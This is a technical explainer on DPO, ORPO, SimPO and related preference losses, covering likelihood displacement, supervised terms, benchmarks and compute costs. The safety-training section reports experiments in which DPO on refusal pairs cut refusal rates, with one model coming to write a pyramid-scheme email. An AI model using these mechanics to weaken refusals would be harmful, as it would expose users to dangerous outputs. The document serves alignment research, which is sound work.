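Suppose training lowers the log-likelihood of the chosen answer from −10 to −12 and that of the rejected answer from −11 to −20. The gap between them widens by 7, so at $\beta = 0.1$ the DPO loss drops from 0.69 to $-\log\sigma(0.7) = 0.40$. The loss improves even though the chosen answer is now only about one seventh as probable as before.

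The table compares this with two other changes that widen the gap by the same amount. The last column gives the supervised loss, $-\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$.

| Change from the start | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | DPO loss | Supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −10 | −11 | 0.69 | 10 |
| Both answers fall | −12 | −20 | 0.40 | 12 |
| Only the rejected answer falls | −10 | −18 | 0.40 | 10 |
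| Only the chosen answer rises | −3 | −11 | 0.40 | 3 |

DPO treats the last three rows as equally good. A supervised term distinguishes them, and when both answers become less likely, it adds 2 units times its weight to the loss.

When both answers in a pair become less probable, other answers must become more probable, and the DPO loss doesn't determine which. If the chosen answer is a refusal, the probability may go to a differently worded refusal, which is harmless, or to an answer that complies.

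### How a chosen answer loses probability

The gradient of the DPO loss does push the chosen answer up. Writing $\hat r(y)$ for $\beta\log(p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\underbrace{\beta\,\sigma\bigl(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\bigr)}_{\delta}\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr]$$

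The upward push on the chosen answer and the downward push on the rejected one have the same strength, $\delta$. The chosen answer can still fall, because both answers come from the same weights and lowering one can drag the other down with it. If $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-likelihoods, a small training step on one pair changes the chosen answer's log-likelihood in proportion to

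$$\delta\,\bigl(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\bigr)$$

The dot product $g_w \cdot g_l$ measures how similarly the chosen and rejected answers depend on the model's weights. The chosen answer becomes less probable when $\|g_w\|^2 - g_w \cdot g_l$ is negative. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unintentional Unalignment* that a supervised term with weight $\lambda$ adds $\lambda\|g_w\|^2$, which is never negative, to this difference.

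The two results together show how large the supervised term's weight $\lambda$ must be. Let $c$ be the ratio of $g_w \cdot g_l$ to $\|g_w\|^2$. The chosen answer's log-probability changes in proportion to $\delta(1-c) + \lambda$. At the start of training with $\beta = 0.1$, $\delta$ is 0.05. If $c = 3$, DPO alone lowers the chosen answer's log-probability, while adding the supervised term with any $\lambda$ above 0.1 raises it. A ratio well above 1 is plausible when the rejected answer is longer, because more tokens contribute to its gradient.

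Razin and colleagues named this likelihood displacement. Other researchers had already observed it, and it is still common. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a run in which the chosen answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected one's fell throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports the same pattern in models that process images and text. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes DPO's tendency to drive both answers' probabilities to zero.

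Displacement is not always harmful. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected answers while the model's performance improved. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the lost probability moves to answers about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when it moves to much worse ones.

In a very small experiment, researchers found that DPO can lower the probability of the preferred answer and shift it to tokens with either a similar or an opposite meaning. They asked three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters whether they agreed with a statement, and allowed a one-token answer. After a round of supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with DPO on one prompt and one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten prompts. The probability of the preferred token fell at some point in every configuration, by between 0.21 and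 0.96. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to other spellings such as "yes", which is benign. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained probability.

The switch to "Yes" was brief. In the OLMo-1B runs, "Yes" had gained 0.40 on average after five training steps, but by step 25 variants of "no" had gained the most. A developer who stopped training early would therefore have had a model that often gave the opposite of the intended answer.

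Razin and colleagues explain the switch geometrically. A language model stores a vector for each token and scores the token by how well that vector matches the current context's vector. Training with DPO on a one-token pair moves the context's vector towards the difference between the preferred and rejected tokens' vectors. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so subtracting one vector from the other removes much of what makes "No" negative. In Gemma-2B, the part of the difference along the vector for "No" had length 0.16, and the part at right angles to it had length 3.14. Training therefore moved the model almost entirely in directions unrelated to "No", and tokens whose vectors lay in those directions became more likely.

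For longer answers, they derived a measure of similarity called the CHES score (centred hidden embedding similarity). At each token, the model represents the text so far as a vector, its hidden embedding. If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of these vectors over the chosen and the rejected answer,

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden embeddings in place of gradients. A high score predicts that the chosen answer will become less probable. The derivation assumes that training can adjust each hidden embedding freely, and it sets a group of coefficients to one although almost a third of them are negative in practice. The score still predicted well when Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Groups with higher scores always produced larger falls in the probability of the chosen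 answers, and with low-scoring pairs that probability rose. The number of edits separating the two answers in a pair did not predict the outcome.

### Safety training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement could damage safety training. They tried to increase refusals in two chat models that already refused most dangerous requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They used 435 of the 450 unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench and kept 15% for testing. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model and used a judge model to label each one as a refusal or not. They preferred refusals to non-refusals, and when both answers were of the same type, they used a reward model to choose between them. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO, for one pass through the data.

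On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts. The log-likelihood of the chosen answers fell by an average of 59 units for Gemma and 48 for Llama. In one example, Llama at first gave two almost identical refusals to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

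This test measured whether the safety training worked at all, not whether it was robust. The prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, and the models had no later fine-tuning. The result is also striking because safety training often trades helpfulness against caution, and these models had no helpfulness data to encourage compliance.

The preference pairs explain the drop in refusals. Because the models already refused most requests, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. DPO therefore trained the models to make one refusal less probable than another, much as with "No" and "Never", and some of the probability shifted to harmful answers. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher length-adjusted CHES scores than pairs with one of each. When Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two refusals, or only on pairs of two non-refusals, refusal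 rates dropped as they had with the full data.

They compared three remedies:

- Adding a supervised term to the DPO loss prevented the drop in refusals.
- Training on pairs of a human-labelled refusal and a human-labelled non-refusal, taken from a range of other models, also prevented it.
- Keeping only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates by more than the supervised term did. That left fewer than twenty pairs per model. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals dropped again with more.

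The log-likelihoods complicate the case for the supervised term. With the term, the log-likelihood of the chosen refusals rose by 20 units for Gemma and 29 for Llama. With the filtered data, it fell by 46 and 28 units, yet the models refused more often, so the probability must have moved largely to other refusals. Keeping the chosen answer probable is therefore one way to protect refusals, but it isn't necessary. A fall in log-likelihood during training doesn't by itself show that safety has suffered, so a developer has to sample answers and count the refusals to find out.

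The experiment is limited evidence against DPO in general. Razin and colleagues used small training sets and the largest learning rate that kept training stable, which probably made the effect stronger. When each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer from another model, plain DPO made the chosen refusals more probable. The researchers did not test ORPO, but list it among the methods that others might examine.

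### Why the push towards refusal fades

Even with well-separated pairs, DPO puts less and less effort into raising the refusal. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, showed this by treating an answer as a single token and looking at the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability under the reference model, with subscripts $s$ for the safe answer and $h$ for the harmful one. DPO raises the safe answer's score with a strength proportional to

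$$\frac{\rho_h^{\,\beta}}{\rho_s^{\,\beta} + \rho_h^{\,\beta}}$$

Once the safe answer's score has gained $C$ more than the harmful one's, this fraction is at most $e^{-\beta C}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, it starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.33 after the 7-unit gain of the worked example, to 0.1 after a gain of 22 and to 0.007 after a gain of 50. The fraction shrinks by the same amount whether the safe answer's score rises or the harmful one's falls. Training can therefore nearly stop even if the safe answer is no more probable than at the start.

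Zhao, Cai and colleagues write that DPO stops raising the safe answer's probability once it is "a bit" ahead. Strictly, the push fades but never reaches zero. A gain of 22 units is large for one token but much less so for a whole answer. The log-probability of a 200-token harmful answer falls by 22 units if that of each token falls by just 0.11, so slight changes spread over a long answer can remove most of the pressure to refuse.

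A supervised term pushes the chosen answer up with constant strength, regardless of the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Its effect tapers off only as the chosen answer's probability approaches 1. The supervised part of ORPO behaves the same way. Zhao, Cai and colleagues propose DOOR, which combines a supervised term with a separate penalty on harmful answers.

They also raise a concern about answers outside the preference pair. DPO does not explicitly penalise these answers, and a step that favours the safe answer over the harmful one may make some of them more likely too. This could matter because many jailbreak prompts work by steering the model into text unlike its safety training. This part of the argument is a conjecture based on the form of the gradient.

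### Losses that combine the two

Several methods besides ORPO combine a supervised and a contrastive term in one loss. They differ in how the contrastive term compares the answers and in whether it uses a reference model.

Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used a margin. Their loss, in the form that *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes, is

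$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) + \log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \lambda \log p_\theta(y_{\text{target}} \mid x)$$

The contrastive part is positive until the chosen answer leads the rejected one by the margin $m$, and exactly zero after that. The supervised part trains on a target answer, either the chosen one or one from the earlier supervised data. On a summarisation task, combining the two improved on supervised fine-tuning alone and was competitive with reinforcement learning.

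*RRHF* (2023) ranks any number of answers to the same prompt. For two answers, and with $P_\theta$ for the token-averaged probability, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \max\bigl(0,\; \log P_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log P_\theta(y_w \mid x)\bigr) - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This loss has no margin, so the contrastive term vanishes as soon as the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. If the two answers in the worked example have the same length, the chosen one scores higher from the start and the loss reduces to plain supervised fine-tuning. In safety training, if a model already scores the refusal higher, the contrastive term would do nothing to make the harmful answer less probable.

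*Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, CPO, for machine translation. As *InPars+* (2025) explains, supervised fine-tuning can't do better than the human translations it imitates, and it has no means of rejecting the errors in them. CPO replaces DPO's reference model with a uniform distribution, which gives every answer the same probability and so drops out of the formula. It then adds a supervised term:

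$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CPO}} = -\log\sigma\bigl(\beta\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \beta\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr) - \log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

In the worked example, when both answers become less likely, the contrastive part of the loss falls from 0.64 to 0.37 and the supervised part rises from 10 to 12. The supervised part dominates, as it does in ORPO.

Other researchers kept the whole DPO loss and added a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term, which is another name for the supervised loss on the chosen answer. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) did so for reasoning tasks, and describes the term as crucial for performance. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026), which adopted the method and also found it better than plain DPO, writes the loss as

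$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen answer. Meta used an NLL term with a weight of 0.2 for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives two reasons: it preserved the desired formatting, and it kept the chosen answers from losing probability. Meta also excluded formatting tokens from the contrastive loss. These tokens appear in both answers, so DPO tries to raise and lower them at the same time, which is a small-scale version of the problem with similar answers.

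Dividing the NLL term by the answer's length greatly weakens the protection it gives. In the worked example with a weight of 0.2, the undivided term rises by 0.4 when the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 2. The DPO loss falls by only 0.29, so the total loss rises. If the term is instead averaged over a chosen answer of 20 tokens, it rises by only 0.02, and the total loss still falls.

The same arithmetic gives a general limit. The DPO loss starts at 0.69 and can't go below zero, so if training lowers the total loss, the weighted supervised term can have risen by at most 0.69. If that term is summed over tokens, the log-probability of the chosen answers can have fallen by at most $0.69/\alpha$ on average, or 3.5 for a weight of 0.2. If it is averaged over tokens, the limit is 3.5 per token, which would let the probability of the chosen answers fall almost to zero. DPO alone has no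 such limit.

DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty that is active only when the chosen answer is less probable than it was under the reference model. *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (2025) describes the penalty as an extra term inside the comparison, which gives

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \lambda\max\!\left(0,\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

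With $\lambda = 5$, the 2-unit drop in the chosen answer in the worked example subtracts 10 units from the gap. The bracket falls from 7 to −3, and the total loss rises from 0.69 to 0.85. But because the penalty sits inside the sigmoid, a further drop in the rejected answer can offset it. If the rejected answer dropped by another 20 units, the loss would be 0.17, with the chosen answer still 2 units down. The penalty also disappears once the chosen answer is back at its original level, so DPOP guards against displacement but does not keep training the model on the chosen answer as a full supervised term does.

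### SimPO, which drops both

*SimPO* (2024) goes the other way and removes the reference model without adding a supervised term. As *MDPO* (2025) gives it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log p_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log p_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

The loss compares answers by average log-likelihood per token, and $\gamma$ is the target margin by which the chosen answer should score higher. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) explains the reason for this score. A model generates text according to its own probabilities, so training should rank answers by those probabilities. DPO instead ranks them by how much their probabilities have changed from the reference model's, and the two rankings often disagree.

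Like DPO, SimPO rewards only the gap between the chosen and rejected answers. If both answers in the worked example have 10 tokens, with $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$, the loss drops from 1.17 to 0.44 even though the chosen answer has become less probable. Yet the SimPO paper reports that the method consistently outperformed existing ones. So on general preference data, a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning can do well without either safeguard.

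Length normalisation may provide some of the missing protection in safety training. Razin and colleagues proved that the chosen answer's log-likelihood gets an extra upward push when the loss gives it more weight than the rejected answer's. SimPO weights each answer's log-likelihood by $\beta$ divided by the answer's length, so a refusal gets the larger weight only if it is shorter than the harmful answer. ORPO's contrastive term also gives more weight to the shorter answer.

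| Method | Reference model in the loss | Supervised term | Form of contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Sigmoid of the change in the log-likelihood gap |
| DPO + NLL | Yes | Yes | As in DPO |
| DPO-Positive | Yes | Partial: a penalty when the chosen answer falls below its reference level | As in DPO, with the penalty inside the sigmoid |
| SLiC-HF | No | Yes, on a target answer | Log-likelihood gap, up to a fixed margin |
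| RRHF | No | Yes | Gap in average log-likelihood, with no margin |
| CPO | No | Yes | Sigmoid of the log-likelihood gap |
| ORPO | No | Yes | Sigmoid of the log odds ratio, from averaged probabilities |
| SimPO | No | No | Sigmoid of the gap in average log-likelihood, with a target margin |

### A theoretical case for the supervised term

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) derives the supervised term from a principle, whereas most of these methods added it because it worked. The paper addresses over-optimisation, in which a model learns to give answers that the learned reward wrongly rates highly. A reward learned from a finite set of comparisons is least reliable for answers unlike those in the data, and training can drive the model towards those answers.

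A supervised term can rule out bad solutions that a purely contrastive loss allows. In one example, a prompt has three possible answers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data consist of one comparison, in which $a$ beat $b$. The DPO loss is then $\log(1 + (p(b)/p(a))^\beta)$, and any model with $p(b) = 0$ and $p(a) > 0$ minimises it. One such model splits its probability equally between $a$ and $c$, so it gives the worst answer half the time. With $-\log p(a)$ added, the loss is lowest only when the model always answers $a$.

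The general argument begins with a contest between the model and an adversary who picks the reward function:

$$\max_{p}\,\min_{r}\;\Bigl\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})\bigr] + \mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)\Bigr\}$$

Here $y$ is an answer from the model, $y_0$ is one from a baseline such as the chosen answers in the dataset, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}(r)$ measures how badly the reward function fits the comparisons. The adversary looks for a reward function that scores the model's answers poorly but still fits the data. It can give low rewards to answers that the data don't cover without worsening the fit. The model therefore gains nothing from such answers and does best with those that the data support.

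Liu and colleagues turned this contest into an ordinary loss in three steps. Under certain conditions on the set of possible reward functions, the order of the maximum and the minimum makes no difference, so the model can respond to a reward that is already fixed. Its best response is then the closed-form solution from the derivation of DPO. Substituting that solution back expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities. The fit to the data becomes the DPO loss, and the baseline's reward becomes a supervised loss:

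$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log p_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\bigr]$$

Regularised preference optimisation (RPO) is DPO with an undivided NLL term when the baseline consists of the chosen answers. The derivation also shows why the reference model does not make the supervised term redundant. In the DPO loss, $\beta$ changes only the size of the step for each pair, whereas the supervised term changes the direction of the step.

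Liu and colleagues proved an upper bound on how far the trained model's true reward falls short of that of any model whose answers the data cover well. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ comparisons. The proof assumes that the true reward is among the functions considered and that training finds the exact minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network. It doesn't address an attacker who trains the model further on different data.

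Their experimental results on two models of about 7 billion parameters are in the direction the theory predicts. The chosen answers ended up more probable under RPO than under DPO. GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to DPO's in 56% of comparisons for one model and 54% for the other. Each figure comes from 150 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so neither alone rules out a tie.

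### When the supervised term gets in the way

A supervised term trains the model to imitate the chosen answers, so it helps only to the extent that those answers are good. If its weight is too large, the model can also learn less from comparing chosen and rejected answers. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 for a supervised term added to DPO. At 0.5, the supervised and contrastive losses were about equal at the start of training. A weight of 0.03 gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

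The two terms can also conflict. *LookAlike* (2025) trained models to write plausible wrong options for multiple-choice mathematics questions, a task in which the better and worse answers may differ very little. It attributes RPO's weakness to conflicting gradients, which arise when the preference term favours a change that the supervised term opposes. Alternating between supervised and DPO updates gave better results than RPO or DPO-Positive. This suggests that adding the two losses together at every step causes some of the harm, and that a developer can keep the supervised training without combining the losses this way.

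In other settings, more supervision has worked better. *Reg-DPO* (2025) applied DPO to a video generation model and found that plain DPO made the model steadily worse and sometimes caused it to collapse. Adding a supervised term smoothed the training curves, and performance improved as the term's weight increased.

The supervised term may need a higher weight for refusals than for chat. Razin and colleagues tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 and kept whichever gave the most refusals, which was 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma. Both are above the 0.03 that worked best for general helpfulness, although the models, the data and the scale of the losses differed. A developer who tunes the weight on a chat benchmark could therefore choose one too small to prevent displacement in the safety data.

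## How do the methods compare on ordinary tasks, and what do they cost?

On general chat data, ORPO makes a model more useful than supervised fine-tuning alone does, and each training step takes less compute than a DPO step. The 2024 paper that introduced ORPO reported a large lead over supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. That lead disappeared when other researchers tuned DPO more carefully, although ORPO often preserved mathematical ability better. In a 2026 experiment, two models that already worked well became much worse after ORPO.

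### The original results

Hong and colleagues trained Phi-2 on UltraFeedback in three ways and tested each version on AlpacaEval 1.0, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Phi-2 won 48.4% of comparisons after SFT, 50.6% after SFT and then DPO, and 71.8% after ORPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, the three versions won 0.1%, 0.8% and 6.4%.

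The comparisons for larger models mostly use published scores. After ORPO, the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 won 81.3% of comparisons on the first test, while Meta's own chat versions won 71.3% at 7 billion parameters and 81.1% at 13 billion. Mistral won 87.9% after ORPO, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr β, which another team had built from Mistral with SFT and then DPO. On the second test the two scored about the same, at 11.3% and 11.0%. ORPO roughly matched Zephyr β with one pass through a single dataset, whereas Zephyr's developers had also used UltraChat, a large set of conversations.

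The comparison with DPO is weaker than it appears from the Phi-2 figures. DPO improved on SFT by only 2.3 points, with a standard error of 1.8 on each score. Hong and colleagues trained DPO with a single value of $\beta$, 0.1, and a learning rate (the size of each training step) of $5 \times 10^{-6}$. Gorbatovski and colleagues later searched for the best DPO settings on UltraFeedback with other models and chose a $\beta$ of 0.01 or less and learning rates of $10^{-6}$ or less. SFT also made only one pass through the data, while DPO made up to three and ORPO up to ten. For DPO and ORPO, the researchers kept the version with the lowest evaluation loss. Since ORPO at a low weight is mostly supervised fine-tuning, some of its lead over SFT may come from longer training.

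ORPO has no usable baseline for comparison on Llama-2. Hong and colleagues write that their own SFT and DPO versions of the model gave "outputs that could not be evaluated", and they take this as support for ORPO. They don't say what was wrong with the outputs, but the DPO version did produce text, because elsewhere in the paper they measure how varied its answers were. The baselines may have failed so completely because of bad settings.

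The controlled experiments used OPT models of three sizes. A reward model trained on the same preference data picked the better of two answers, and the table gives the share of comparisons that ORPO won.

| OPT model | Against SFT, HH-RLHF | Against DPO, HH-RLHF | Against SFT, UltraFeedback | Against DPO, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters | 84.0% | 41.7% | 73.2% | 48.8% |
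| 350 million | 82.7% | 49.4% | 80.5% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 78.0% | 70.9% | 69.4% | 57.8% |

ORPO clearly beat SFT at every model size, but clearly beat DPO only at the largest. Hong and colleagues point out that ORPO did better against DPO as model size increased. This trend did not continue in later experiments with models of 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Memory and computation

DPO needs four forward passes, the calculations that turn text into probabilities, for each preference pair, because both the model being trained and the reference model must process both answers. ORPO has no reference model, so it needs two. Both methods also need a backward pass for each answer through the model being trained, which computes the gradient and takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit of computation and a backward pass takes 2, DPO takes 8 units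 per pair and ORPO takes 6. ORPO therefore reduces total computation by a quarter, even though it halves the number of forward passes.

The *SimPO* paper compared SimPO with DPO on an 8-billion-parameter model. SimPO, which needs the same passes through the model as ORPO, took about 20% less time than DPO and used about 10% less memory per processor.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that removing the frozen copy of a model with 70 billion parameters saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory. This is a modest share of the total, because a frozen copy needs much less memory than a model in training. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes per weight for the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages, while a frozen copy takes 2. Removing the copy then saves 2 bytes out of 18, or about 11%, before counting the memory that holds intermediate results.

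DPO can also avoid most of the extra memory use. A developer can run the reference model over the dataset once, store the log-likelihoods and then unload the model. *SimPO* notes that DPO would then need no more memory than the paper's own method, though storing the log-likelihoods in advance wasn't standard practice in 2024. With LoRA, the frozen original weights can serve as the reference model, so no second copy is needed.

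ORPO also replaces two training stages with one. One pass of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answer takes 3 units of compute per pair, and adding one pass of DPO brings the total to 11. One pass of ORPO takes 6. That is still twice the compute of SFT alone, because the model also has to process the rejected answer. ORPO also requires someone to supply that answer.

These savings depend on the number of passes. On the schedule Hong and colleagues used for Phi-2, one pass of SFT and three of DPO take 27 units per pair, while ten passes of ORPO take 60. The separate SFT stage can also be short. Gorbatovski and colleagues found that fine-tuning on a tenth of UltraChat, about 21,000 examples, before the preference stage gave at least 95% of the final score reached with the whole dataset.

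### Comparisons with tuned baselines

The *SimPO* paper compared ORPO with DPO on four starting models, searching over learning rates and loss settings separately for each method. Two of the models had received only supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, and the other two were finished chat models released by their developers. The table gives the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, corrected for the judge's preference for long answers, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

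| Starting model | Chat: start | Chat: DPO | Chat: ORPO | Maths: start | Maths: DPO | Maths: ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B after SFT | 8.4 | 15.1 | 14.7 | 28.1 | 21.8 | 42.2 |
| Mistral 7B, finished | 17.1 | 26.8 | 24.5 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3 8B after SFT | 6.2 | 18.2 | 12.2 | 46.3 | 38.7 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3 8B, finished | 26.0 | 40.3 | 28.5 | 68.7 | 49.8 | 64.6 |

ORPO improved chat performance from every starting point, but DPO improved it more. The gap was negligible for the first model and large for the last. The learning-rate search may have put ORPO at a disadvantage, because it stopped at $10^{-6}$ and ORPO's inventors had used $8 \times 10^{-6}$. The researchers were also promoting their own method, SimPO, which came first on this test in all four settings.

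On mathematics, DPO lowered accuracy with all four models, though by only 0.2 points with the finished Mistral model. With the other three, ORPO scored well above DPO. *SimPO* attributes this largely to ORPO's supervised term, and its results for other methods support that explanation. With both Llama-3 models, all four methods that have a supervised term (ORPO, CPO, SLiC-HF and RRHF) scored higher on GSM8K than all five that don't. In later experiments with the finished Llama-3 model, adding a supervised term to SimPO raised its score from 55.7 to 64.1. The pattern didn't hold with the Mistral models. The two groups' scores overlapped on the finished model, and RRHF fell to 4.8 on the other despite its supervised term.

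Gorbatovski and colleagues measured how the supervised term affects chat performance, separately from the effect of the starting point. They trained Llama-3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, using the chosen answers for SFT and the pairs for preference training, and tuned each version. The scores are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT alone | 6.7% |
| Full ORPO loss, from the pretrained model | 14.8% |
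| SFT, then the full ORPO loss | 13.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO's contrastive term alone | 24.1% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% |

ORPO's contrastive term performed as well as DPO once the supervised term was removed. Keeping the supervised term in the second stage lowered the score by more than 10 points. Gorbatovski and colleagues had suspected that the supervised term might be redundant, since the contrastive term already raises the chosen answer's probability. In the single-stage runs, the best weight on the contrastive term was 1, the largest they tried and at least four times what Hong and colleagues used for their main models. Both results suggest that ORPO's original setup gives the contrastive term too little weight relative to the supervised term to get the best chat scores.

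The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The full loss did best at the highest learning rate tried for that stage, so trying higher rates might have narrowed the gap. The gap may also depend on the task. When the same researchers trained a smaller model to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred the summaries from tuned DPO in 91.2% of comparisons and those from the contrastive term alone in 90.2%.

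### Two models that got worse

*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg et al., 2026) compared six preference methods on three small models. Each model answered the MT-Bench questions before and after training, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers out of 10.

| Model | Before | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
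| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |

The small differences mean little because each score averages only 80 graded answers. ORPO's effect on Llama and Qwen is far too large to be explained by the small sample. Llama's scores fell in all eight categories, including mathematics (from 8.25 to 2.75) and the humanities (from 5.70 to 1.30).

All three were already instruction-tuned, whereas Hong and colleagues designed ORPO for pretrained models. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because SmolLM3 was also tuned and barely changed, and the already tuned Llama-3 and Mistral models in the *SimPO* experiments improved at chat after ORPO.

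The learning rate may be another cause. Sinha and colleagues used $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for ORPO, ten times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ they used for DPO and SimPO, and they report no search for better values. Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best results with the full ORPO loss at $10^{-5}$ from a pretrained model but at $10^{-6}$ from a fine-tuned one, although they searched a different range for each. By that standard, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ was too high for a model that had already been fine-tuned. However, Sinha and colleagues trained with LoRA, which usually needs higher learning rates than full fine-tuning, so this rate would not normally destroy a model. The lower rate may instead have barely changed the DPO and SimPO models. A simple classifier that used Llama's internal activations to tell chosen from rejected answers was right 84.4% of the time before training and 84.6% after SimPO.

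The contrastive term is a less likely cause, because at its weight of 0.1 the loss mostly rewards imitating the chosen answers. Sinha and colleagues took these answers from UltraFeedback, where other models had written them, and cut each example off at 512 tokens. In the *SimPO* experiments with finished models, the starting model wrote both answers in each pair, so imitating the better one required little change. Imitating unfamiliar or truncated text could do more damage, and DPO has no term that rewards imitation. This explanation is a conjecture, since Sinha and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

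Their analysis of the models' internals doesn't establish why ORPO lowered the scores either. After ORPO, the classifier's accuracy on Llama fell from 84.4% to 78.6%, and a prominent internal feature became much less active. But accuracy also fell after DPO, to 80.3%, and that model still answered well. Plain supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers would be a more direct test. If it lowered the scores as much as ORPO did, imitating those answers would be the cause. Running ORPO and DPO at the same learning rates would show how much the learning rate contributed.

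### When a combined loss makes sense

ORPO suits a pretrained model that has not learned to hold a conversation, particularly when the developer has preference pairs and wants a single training stage. In experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, ORPO's chat score in that setting was more than double that of SFT. A developer who can run two stages will probably get a better chat model from a short round of SFT followed by a purely contrastive loss. The supervised term is more attractive when the model has abilities, such as mathematics, that preference training might erode.

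The chosen answers have to be good enough to imitate. When Hong and colleagues switched to a cleaned version of UltraFeedback of similar size, Mistral's win rate on AlpacaEval 1.0 rose from 87.9% to 91.4%. In the *SimPO* experiments, relabelling the finished Llama-3 model's own answers with a stronger reward model raised ORPO's chat score from 28.5 to 38.1. DPO's score also rose, from 40.3 to 48.2, so ORPO remained behind.

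It is safer to train a finished chat model on answers it could have written itself, and to start with a low learning rate. This matters for safety training because developers often add it to a model that already follows instructions. They would need to test ordinary abilities as well as refusals. These chat scores would not measure over-refusal or the accuracy lost when ORPO is used for benign fine-tuning.

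## Do models taught to refuse with ORPO resist jailbreak prompts better?

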